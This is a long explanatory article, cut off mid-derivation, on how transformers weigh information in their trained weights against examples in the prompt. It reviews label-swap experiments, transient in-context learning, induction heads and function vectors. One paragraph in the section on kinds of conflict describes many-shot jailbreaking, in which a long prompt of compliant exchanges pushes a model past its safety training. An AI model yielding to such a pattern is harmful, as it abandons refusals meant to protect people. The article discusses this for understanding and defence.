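# How in-context learning and fine-tuned weights interact in language models

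## What does a model learn in its weights, and what from its prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The result depends on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights, also called parameters, are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is all the text the model is processing at that moment, including instructions, pasted documents, worked examples and earlier turns of a conversation.

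In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) distinguish in-weights learning from in-context learning. In-weights learning is a change in behaviour that training stores in the model's parameters. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that the prompt causes without changing the parameters.

The information in a model's weights and in its prompt usually agrees, so it makes no difference which one the output follows. If a person pastes in an encyclopedia article about France and asks for the capital, the model will answer Paris whichever source it uses. But when the prompt contradicts training, the source the model follows determines whether a user can correct its outdated facts with a document, and whether an attacker can undo its safety training with a long enough message.

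### How training sets the weights

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It does this by reducing the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The NLL is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

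The first and largest stage is pretraining, which applies this procedure to an enormous body of general text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught the models to handle long documents. The product is a base model, a model after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. (The line is blurrier than the definition suggests. The middle stage of Olmo 3 deliberately included some instruction data.)

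A base model continues text. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

Fine-tuning, the further training that makes this difference, comes in three main forms, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines compactly:

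- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token procedure but applies it to pairs of a prompt and a good response. When the aim is to teach a model to follow requests, this is instruction tuning.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known version, adjusts the weights on these pairs directly.
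- In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a fixed rule that checks, say, a mathematical answer.

RLHF belongs to both of the last two categories, since it learns from preferences through reinforcement. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model which token comes next after text that resembles its examples, while RLHF rates whole responses and includes negative feedback about what to avoid. One of RLHF's early popular uses was safety training, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests and respond in a decent manner.

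All of these methods edit the weights that pretraining produced, so a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of American presidents. Fine-tuning also tends to take less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for training the base model and about 9 for everything after. Training time does not measure how firmly a behaviour has taken hold, so a shorter stage does not necessarily produce shallower behaviour.

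### What stays fixed when the model runs

Running a trained model on a prompt is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, while the model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, from the prompt and then discards them. In-context learning therefore has to happen entirely in the activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack then adds something to it. The sum at any point is called the residual stream. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers long at every position in the text. *Where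 Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel that carries information between the model's components across layers and positions.

Two kinds of component write to each position's stream. One is the attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It scores how relevant each earlier position is, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to weight the information it adds to the current position's stream. The literature calls these proportions "attention weights", but they are activations, which change with every prompt. The parameters are the matrices used to compute them.

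The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feedforward layer, processes each position separately. Many researchers interpret it as a store of keys and values, in which a pattern in the stream activates a key and the layer adds the matching value. This interpretation makes MLP layers a natural place to look for stored facts, but *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) notes that there are two versions of it.

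After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Only the last position has access to the entire input, so attention heads must carry there anything that examples at the top of a long prompt contribute to the answer. Because every component adds its output to the stream, a token's final score is a sum of contributions, some raising it and some lowering it. In a conflict, different components can push the scores of two rival answers in opposite directions.

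### A classifier with its labels swapped

A prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews might contain an instruction to label each review positive or negative, followed by several labelled reviews and a new review without a label. Each labelled review is a shot, meaning a worked example (input and answer) placed in the prompt. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, and one with several is few-shot.

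The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, limits the number of shots. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Olmo 3 has a window of about 65,000 tokens. If a labelled review takes 40 tokens, GPT-3 can fit roughly 50 shots and Olmo 3 roughly 1,600.

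Now we swap the labels in the examples, so that every glowing review is labeled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". The new review is "A warm, funny film with a perfect ending."

| Examples in the prompt | Trained weights favour | Examples favour | If the output is "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | positive | – | The trained tendency shows |
| Correct labels | positive | positive | Either source could explain it |
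| Swapped labels | positive | negative | The trained tendency prevailed |

The middle row is the reason researchers use such an unusual task. Under ordinary conditions, an observer can't tell whether a correct answer came from the model's weights or from its prompt.

A model's prior is how strongly the trained model favours an answer or behaviour before the prompt gives evidence for another. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples in the prompt could override the prior. They swapped the examples' labels but scored the model against the true labels of the test items, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score 0%. Accuracy above 50% means the prior prevailed, and accuracy well below 50% means the examples did, which happened with some large models but not with the small ones. Scores near 50% are hard to interpret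 because, with 100 test items in a dataset, pure guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

It also helps to record what the model does without examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, compares each few-shot answer with the same model's zero-shot answer and with the label that the examples imply. However, his "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label. Swapping always changes the label, so no answer can match both. The rate of exactly zero that he reports therefore follows from the definition and is not evidence about the model.

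Accuracy can also miss changes in the model's predictions, because it depends only on the most likely answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that with no examples the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.02 for the warm, funny film. The NLL of "negative" is then −ln 0.02 = 3.91. After eight swapped examples, the probability rises to 0.40 and the NLL drops to −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Accuracy doesn't change, because "positive" is still the most likely label, even though the examples have moved the model most of the way to switching its answer. For an answer of several tokens, the NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs.

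### Three kinds of conflict

In the swapped classifier, the examples contradict the meanings the model has learned for the labels. It learned what "negative" means from a vast amount of text, but the few dozen reviews in the prompt imply a different meaning. The new rule isn't written in any single example, so the model can only infer it from the pattern across them.

A statement in the prompt can also contradict a fact stored in the weights, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. For example, a prompt might contain a passage saying that Al Gore was president of the United States in 2006, followed by a question about who held the office that year. The weights make the model more likely to answer Bush, but the passage makes Gore a more likely answer. All the evidence in the prompt comes from one sentence, and its credibility matters in a way that it does not for a list of labelled reviews.

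The remaining conflict is between behavior shown in the prompt and behavior learned in training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but the prompt contains a series of exchanges in which an assistant grants them. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a long prompt with such exchanges so that the model continues the pattern. The model's tendency to refuse comes largely from fine-tuning, whereas its knowledge of word meanings and facts about presidents comes mostly from pretraining.

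People would also want different outcomes in the three cases. Someone who deliberately redefines two labels presumably wants the model to use the new definitions. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the right outcome depends on whether the passage is true, since the model should trust a newer document over an outdated memory but not a forged one. Developers want safety training to hold no matter how many examples in the prompt go against it. A model that always followed the prompt, or always ignored it, would get some of these cases wrong.

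### How long each effect lasts

A prompt can influence a model only while its text stays in the context window. If a user deletes the swapped reviews and asks again about the warm, funny film, the model returns to its original behavior because its parameters haven't changed. Brown and colleagues stress that their tests of GPT-3 involved no weight updates, even though its scores rose with the number of examples. A chat product that "remembers" a user by pasting saved notes into each new prompt is still using in-context learning.

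If a developer fine-tunes the classifier on swapped labels, the altered weights remain in place for every later prompt from every user, with no examples needed, until someone retrains the model or restores an older copy. Fine-tuning can also alter conversations that the developer never considered, whereas a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in.

### Why the division is imperfect

Weights and prompt don't act independently, because the prompt has no effect until trained weights process it. Training produces the matrices that let an attention head find a relevant earlier example. Brown and colleagues accordingly describe in-context learning as an inner loop of adaptation that relies on skills absorbed into the parameters during an outer loop of training. They leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. The swapped classifier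 could be doing either, since text from the web presumably includes some reversed labels and some sarcasm.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, split a prediction into a weights component, which depends only on the parameters, and a context component, which depends on both the parameters and the examples. They add that the split is conceptual, so the two components should not be expected to exist as separate parts of the network. A zero-shot test does not completely isolate the model's prior either, because it still needs an instruction, and a different wording might bring out a somewhat different tendency.

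"The prompt won" is shorthand for saying that the trained weights, given this prompt, produced an answer they would not have produced without the contrary evidence in it. The shorthand works well enough while the weights stay the same, but it is less reliable across fine-tuning, which can change both the model's prior and its response to evidence. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model, became less able to learn from the prompt after they fine-tuned it to memorise certain data.

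## When does training produce a model that relies on the prompt?

Pretraining lowers the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the next token. This loss is the same whether a correct prediction came from the weights or from earlier text. Suppose a document mentions "Alan Turing" five times. A model can predict "Turing" after the fifth "Alan" because "Turing" often follows "Alan" in the training data, or because it did so the previous four times in this document. Both ways of predicting lower the loss, and gradient descent produces some mixture of the two that nobody specifies in advance. Most of what researchers know about this mixture comes from very small models trained on artificial data.

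### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task that much of this work adapts. The task uses Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class, labeled with a number that stays the same throughout training. In each training sequence, the transformer sees eight images, each followed by its label, and then has to predict the label of a ninth image, the query.

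In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight examples. Another character also appears three times, so a model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. A model can solve the sequence by finding a matching image and copying the label next to it, or by remembering the label from earlier sequences. In a non-bursty sequence, the examples are drawn at random and rarely include the query's character, so a model can usually solve it only by remembering the label.

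Both strategies give the same answer on a bursty sequence, so Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested them separately. To measure in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. They scored only those two outputs, so guessing gives 50%. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the trained labels but left the query's character out of the examples. Guessing succeeds about once in 1,600 tries on this test. They also repeated the in-context test with familiar characters relabelled 0 and 1, so that the prompt directly conflicts with the weights, and got similar results.

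### What kind of data favours the prompt

Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the memory test. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. This is partly because each class appears less often when there are more of them, but the models with many classes memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each class. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many classes, and did not emerge from bursty data with few classes.

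Two further changes to the training data also made the model rely more on the prompt. The first gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence, much as an ambiguous word tends to keep one meaning within a document. The second made the images within a class more varied. Its effect surprised the researchers, since varied images make the task harder, but the variation hampered memorising more than it hampered copying from the prompt.

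When every class was equally common, no model kept both the ability to label new characters from the prompt and knowledge of the training characters in its weights. Chan and colleagues then drew the classes from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class ranked *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^a. With a = 0 all classes are equally common, and with a = 1 the top class appears ten times as often as the tenth. At a = 1 the model could label new characters from the prompt and also knew the ten most common characters from its weights, but its recall of the rare ones stayed at chance. With much more skew, in-context learning disappeared. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

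So a single model might rely on its weights for common items and on the prompt for rare ones.

The role of architecture is less clear. Attention helps, but data diversity also has an effect without it. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never got above chance on the in-context test, even with as many parameters as the transformer. But in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found that multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, also shift from memory to context as the data become more diverse. They need somewhat more diversity than transformers do, and on a regression task they stopped learning from the prompt beyond 26 examples.

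### In-context learning can fade

The 2022 experiments stopped after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for longer, in most runs for 50 million steps. They made every training sequence bursty, so the answer was always available in the prompt. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then disappeared, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice that in-context learning had disappeared.

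The effect survived most of the changes they tried:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect, and a similar rate of fading |
| A wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More classes | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images per class (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster fading |
| Zipfian classes, exponent 1 | Much later peak, slow fading |
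| Zipfian classes, exponent 2 | Never appeared |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No fading within the time tested |

Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades during training because the circuits for memorising and for copying from the prompt compete for room in the residual stream. Widening the stream slowed the fading, as this explanation predicts, but a wider model might simply be better at everything. They therefore trained models on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped memorising but did not consistently help copying, so the slower fading probably came from reduced competition. Penalising large weights in the MLP layers or the image encoder also reduced the fading, whereas penalising only the attention layers did not. This makes sense if the MLP layers store the memorised labels.

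Models that kept their in-context learning through this penalty learned little or nothing in their weights. Stopping training at the right moment was the only effective way the researchers found to get both. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) also studied this fading of in-context learning and proposed weight forgetting as a way to control which strategy a model uses.

Competition explains why one strategy would crowd out the other, but not why memory survives. Singh and colleagues conjecture that memory survives because softmax never gives an irrelevant position exactly zero attention, so a label copied from the prompt is always slightly mixed with other labels. A memorised label can avoid this mixing.

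### The strategy that replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem so that they could analyze the model's internal workings. Their transformer had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and each sequence had two labelled characters before the query. They also added two tests. In the first, the prompt contains the query's correct label but pairs it with an image of a different character. In the second, called the flip test, the prompt contains the query's character and another character with their trained labels exchanged, as in the swapped film-review classifier.

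After in-context learning had faded, the model scored barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but 98.7% when the label was present, even beside the wrong image. The model was using associations stored in its weights, but only to choose among the labels in the prompt. The paper calls this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". On the flip test, the model gives the trained answer essentially every time.

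This makes label-swapping experiments harder to interpret. The swapped film reviews contain both "positive" and "negative", so a model that answers "positive" for the warm, funny film might be ignoring the examples, or it might be using them only as a list of possible answers. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need examples that leave out the correct label.

The two strategies share circuitry in layer 2, which does nearly the same thing in both: it finds a label and copies it to the output. During the in-context phase, the model has an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier match for the current item and copies what followed it. Heads in layer 1 pass information from each image to the label after it, and heads in layer 2 find the label whose image matches the query. In the hybrid phase, the layer 1 heads attend to their own positions instead, and the layer 2 heads find the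 label that training paired with the query.

To check this, the researchers combined layers from different training checkpoints and found that the switch from in-context learning to the hybrid happens in layer 1. When they paired layer 2 from the finished model with layer 1 from successive earlier checkpoints, the combined model still switched at the same point in training. If they instead kept layer 1 from a single checkpoint, the model behaved as it had at that checkpoint, whichever later version of layer 2 they attached.

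The shared layer 2 also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though it is later replaced. A model trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given layer 2 from a finished hybrid model. A partly formed hybrid circuit therefore helps in-context learning, and for a while it helps in-context learning more than the hybrid strategy. If the hybrid circuit is already complete when training on bursty data begins, in-context learning never appears.

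The paper condenses this into a toy loss function. Write E₁ for the error of the in-context circuit, which needs three vectors a, b and c to reach their target values, and E₂ for the error of the hybrid, which needs d, b and c. Then

loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + λ · ‖a‖² · ‖d‖²

The shared vectors b and c represent layer 2. The last term penalises having both a and d, which represent the two competing uses of layer 1. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so the in-context circuit forms faster. But it later disappears because, with μ above zero, only perfecting the hybrid brings the product to zero.

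If μ were zero, the faster circuit should win permanently. To get closer to that condition in a real transformer, the researchers made matching easier by using an example in the prompt that was identical to the query image, rather than another person's drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, although the 12-layer comparison model hadn't fully lost its in-context learning either. I find this the most persuasive experiment in the paper's favour, because the idea for the change came from the toy model before anyone had tried it.

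### A gate between two predictors

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Bryan Chan and colleagues, approaches the same question through theory. Their simplified model has three parts:

- An in-weight predictor *g* sees only the query. It keeps a separate table entry for each possible query and estimates the label from how often each label came with that query in training.
- An in-context predictor *h* sees the labels in the prompt and averages them, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query.
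- A gate α, between 0 and 1, mixes them: prediction = α · g + (1 − α) · h.

The error of *g* shrinks towards the best achievable value as the query recurs in training, but the error of *h* doesn't, because irrelevant examples in the prompt always contribute to the average. If the prompt contains no relevant example, *h* is nearly useless. An ideal gate would set α to 1 wherever *g* has the lower expected error on new data, and to 0 elsewhere.

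The numbers in this example are invented. There are ten labels, and each class has one correct label. After N examples of a class, a standard estimator that the paper uses for *g* gives the correct label a probability of (N + ½)/(N + 5). Suppose *h* always gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, for a loss of −ln 0.90 = 0.105. One class is common and another is rare. "Later" means after twenty times as much training.

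| Class | Times seen | Loss of *g* (weights) | Loss of *h* (prompt) | Gate selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, early | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.105 | weights |
| Rare, early | 3 | 0.827 | 0.105 | prompt |
| Common, later | 20,000 | 0.0002 | 0.105 | weights |
| Rare, later | 60 | 0.072 | 0.105 | weights |

The model uses the prompt for a class until it has seen that class 40 times, and then uses its weights. Early in training, it has seen only the common class that often, so it uses its weights for that class and the prompt for the rare one, as in the Zipfian experiments. Later it has seen both classes at least 40 times, so it uses its weights for both, and in-context learning has faded.

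A real model doesn't have access to its expected error on new data. But each training sequence tests both predictors before the weights adjust to it, so training can move the gate towards whichever has had the lower loss so far. Chan and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, ordinary gradient methods do this well enough that the average loss approaches that of the best predictor in hindsight.

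The theory also identifies cases in which a model should keep relying on the prompt. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, a model that has memorized the usual label errs with probability p, while a model that copies the label of one example in the prompt errs with probability 2p(1 − p), because either the example's label or the query's could be the wrong one. For p = 0.1, the error rates are 10% and 18%. But if the example and the query always share the same deviation from the usual label, copying produces no errors, while memorization still errs 10% of the time. A surname in a novel is like this second case, since no amount of training on other books would supply it.

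Small transformers mostly behaved as predicted. With five common and five rare classes, copying faded as the training set grew, and it faded sooner for the common classes. It didn't fade when the inputs were noisy enough to keep memory unreliable. There were exceptions. On very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer lost its in-context learning even though a model trained only to memorise never overtook one trained only with relevant examples. When every prompt was relevant and neither inputs nor labels were noisy, in-context learning persisted for millions of steps on synthetic data, while on Omniglot it weakened but didn't vanish. The synthetic result contradicts the 2023 finding of Singh and colleagues. It is unclear which strategy the paper's theory favours there, because the two errors couldn't be measured cleanly.

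The theory also doesn't determine what the gate does when the prompt contradicts a memorised label, because the gate learns only from training data in which the prompt agrees with the weights or is merely unhelpful. The experiments show what it does in that case.

### Eight people and their cities

In the Gemini Nano 1 experiment mentioned earlier, Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter model on eight questions about where someone lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones. The researchers then put a contradicting statement, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", before each question.

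Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. Afterwards, it did so four times, gave the memorised city twice (Kingston for Kaitlyn, for instance), and produced a garbled name, "Kxxh" or "Kjee", twice. The memorised answers became far more likely in most cases, even where the model didn't give them. But the garbled names look like the result of damaged copying rather than recall of the memorised city. When Toronto replaced the invented city, nearly all the answers followed the prompt.

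The test used eight items and no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so it can't show how much of the change came from memorising these particular facts. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the test provides little evidence about whether in-context learning fades over a long pretraining run.

### Races between circuits

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer. They prove that when the data has certain symmetries, gradient descent keeps the relevant weights inside a small space that they can describe exactly. For this model, the space has 28 dimensions, and nearly all the learning happens along four of them.

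Three of the four directions build the induction head. One makes layer 1 attend to the previous token, a second makes layer 2 match the current token to an earlier one, and the third sends the retrieved token to the output. The fourth direction is memory, which maps a token directly to the token it is usually paired with. A model trained only along these four directions developed in much the same way as one trained without that restriction.

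In this model memory forms first, and then it starves the induction head of gradient. Let f_r be the share of queries that involve rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and f_v the share of common-token queries whose answer differs from the usual one. Once memory is in place, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its former size. With 10% rare tokens and 5% unusual answers, that is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, or about a seventh. Only the examples that memory gets wrong still teach the model to read its prompt. Burstiness works the other way. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, the gradient is roughly b times as large.

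The order was reversed in the *Strategy Coopetition* experiments, where in-context learning came first. The results probably differ because Musat and colleagues assume interchangeable associations and fixed, perfectly distinct token vectors, so that memory amounts to a single direction, while the Omniglot models had to learn labels for 12,800 classes of varied drawings, which takes much longer.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) varies how much a model can memorise by changing K, the number of Markov chains that generate its training sequences. Each chain is a table of probabilities for moving from one of ten states to the next. A two-layer transformer can predict the next state by counting transitions in the prompt, or it can use the prompt to recognise which of the K chains it is seeing and then retrieve that chain's table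 from its weights. Both strategies use the prompt, so "memory against context" is too simple a description. Both are in-context learning in the broad sense, but only counting works on a chain that the model never trained on.

What the model learns depends on K, the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, it memorises them. Between about 94 and 7,000, it first learns to count transitions, then memorises the chains with further training. Above 7,000, it seems to keep counting indefinitely, because the chains no longer fit in its weights. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the time to memorise grows with K, because a finite run can't show that a model will never memorise.

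The lower threshold depends on whether the counting circuit or the memorising circuit develops faster. Near 94 chains, models that differed only in their random starting weights and training order either developed the counting circuit early or never did. Slowing the learning of that circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Helping the memorising circuit by giving the model the identity of the chain in use raised it about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a gate like Bryan Chan's, but emphasise a feedback loop. The circuit that currently predicts better gets more weight in the output, and therefore more of the gradient, so it improves faster. A circuit with an early lead can come to dominate even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

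### From small models to large ones

None of the fading experiments used a large language model. The Omniglot transformers had a residual stream of 64 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the 32-layer model mentioned earlier, and their prompts were a handful of labelled items from a closed list. Figures such as 40 sightings, 94 chains or 50 million steps are specific to those experiments, and there is no known way to convert them into pretraining tokens.

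The direction of these effects is more likely to generalise, because different architectures, tasks and theories agree on much of it. Repetition in the training data favours memory, while diversity, rarity and answers that vary from document to document favour use of the prompt. Natural text has all of these properties, which is consistent with large language models having both abilities. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that natural text's many rare words and Zipfian frequencies might explain why nobody had documented the fading of in-context learning in large models. They worried that training small models on ever more data could eventually cause it. The fading may not be complete, because text continually introduces names, definitions and events that the weights could not have stored, and reading the prompt always helps to predict such text. But the model must still rely on memory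 at the beginning of every document, where there is no earlier text to read.

The small-model results don't show whether a particular large model will rely on the prompt or its weights in a particular conflict. They do suggest that the answer will vary by item, with often-repeated associations persisting longer than rare ones. Training loss may be a poor guide, because it fell smoothly in the small models even as their strategy changed. The question could be tested directly by running label-swapping tests on checkpoints saved throughout a large model's pretraining, including prompts that omit the correct label so that the hybrid strategy isn't mistaken for pure memory.

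## How does a transformer learn from examples in the prompt?

Anything the examples contribute to the answer must pass through attention heads, so some researchers have traced which heads carry this information and what they copy. Others have shown that a prompt's effect is mathematically equal to a temporary change in the weights, which has encouraged the idea that in-context learning is a kind of fine-tuning.

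### Matching and copying

The simplest well-understood circuit is the induction head, which also formed in the small Omniglot models. It continues repeated sequences. Take these six tokens, with an invented surname that the weights could not have stored:

Ada – Quill – met – Ben – . – Ada

The likely next token is "Quill", and the model uses attention to predict it. An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The head copies values from these positions, giving more attention to those whose keys better match the query.

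1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. Position 2 now contains its own token, "Quill", and a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, "Ada". Its keys come from the records of previous tokens, so the query matches position 2. The head copies "Quill" from there and raises that token's score in the output.

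One layer isn't enough because, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains, the head's attention to a token must depend on the token before that one. Position 2 has no record of "Ada" for the query to match until the early layer has run.

If "Ada" occurs several times, the head can attend to all the matches at once. Gibson and colleagues found that their Markov-chain models count transitions this way. Three occurrences of "Ada Quill" and one of "Ada Stone" would give "Quill" a probability of roughly 75% and "Stone" roughly 25%.

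Exact matching is not enough to classify the film reviews, however. Suppose every shot ends with "Label:" followed by its label. At the last "Label:", an induction head matches all the earlier ones and copies a mixture of the labels that followed them. If half of those labels are "positive" and half are "negative", the head favors neither, whatever the new review contains. A head could do better by matching reviews with similar meanings, much as the Omniglot models matched different drawings of the same character. Alternatively, the model could build a representation of the task itself.

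### A vector that represents a task

Groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel found such representations at about the same time. Todd's group called them function vectors, and Hendel's called them task vectors. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to extract one. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word.

1. Run the model on many prompts, each with ten correct pairs (hot → cold, tall → short) and a new word. Average each attention head's output over these prompts.
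2. Shuffle the answers (hot → short, tall → cold), so that the pairs no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is how much more likely this makes the right answer.
4. Take the 2% of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for "opposite".

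Yin and Steinhardt then added each task's vector to the residual stream, a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed new shuffled prompts. In all but one of the models they tested, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, averaged over 40 tasks. The shuffled prompts still contained word pairs, whose layout may have helped, but Yin and Steinhardt report that the earlier work also recovered the behaviour with no examples in the prompt.

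The experimenters changed only this vector, so it must help cause the model to perform the task. Presumably the weights, not the vector, store each word's opposite, and the vector selects the operation that retrieves it. This looks more like recognising a familiar task than learning a new one. Brown and colleagues could not tell which of the two GPT-3 was doing.

A compact task vector doesn't settle the matter, however. Gibson and colleagues' models recognised memorised Markov chains using a circuit that also works through a task vector, pooling information from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain. But under some architectural settings, a minimal version of the circuit built by Gibson and colleagues could also predict chains it hadn't been trained on.

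### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. A head scored highly if, at each repeated token, it attended to the token that had followed it the first time. They counted the top 2% of heads on this score as induction heads and the top 2% on the function-vector score as function-vector heads.

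Seven of the models had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5–15%. But the induction and function-vector scores are still correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Simply removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of one kind intact while disabling heads of the other. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average across tasks.

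In tests on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as disabling randomly chosen heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because they used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more on this measure, at least in models above 345 million parameters. That is plausible, because copying helps to predict the names and phrases that long texts repeat, whereas completing a list of word pairs requires working out a rule.

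The two mechanisms may also be related in how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, so copying may contribute more to it early in training.

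The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the study chose them by their effect on correct answers in few-shot prompts and then tested heads on few-shot answers. It chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The study also measured ordinary accuracy, not what happens when the prompt conflicts with the weights. Other researchers have studied such conflicts by looking for heads that favour stored facts or the text in the prompt.

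### The prompt as a temporary change in weights

Examples in the prompt don't change the MLP's weights, but the MLP's output at the last position is the same as if the examples were removed and the weights were changed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this for a transformer block in *Learning without training*, and the central step of the proof takes only a few lines.

Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP. Without the examples, W receives a vector A from the attention layer. With them, it receives A + d, so d is the difference that the examples make. The output is then

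W(A + d) = WA + Wd

Now look for a matrix U that gives the same output from A alone. It has to satisfy (W + U)A = WA + Wd, which means UA = Wd. One solution is

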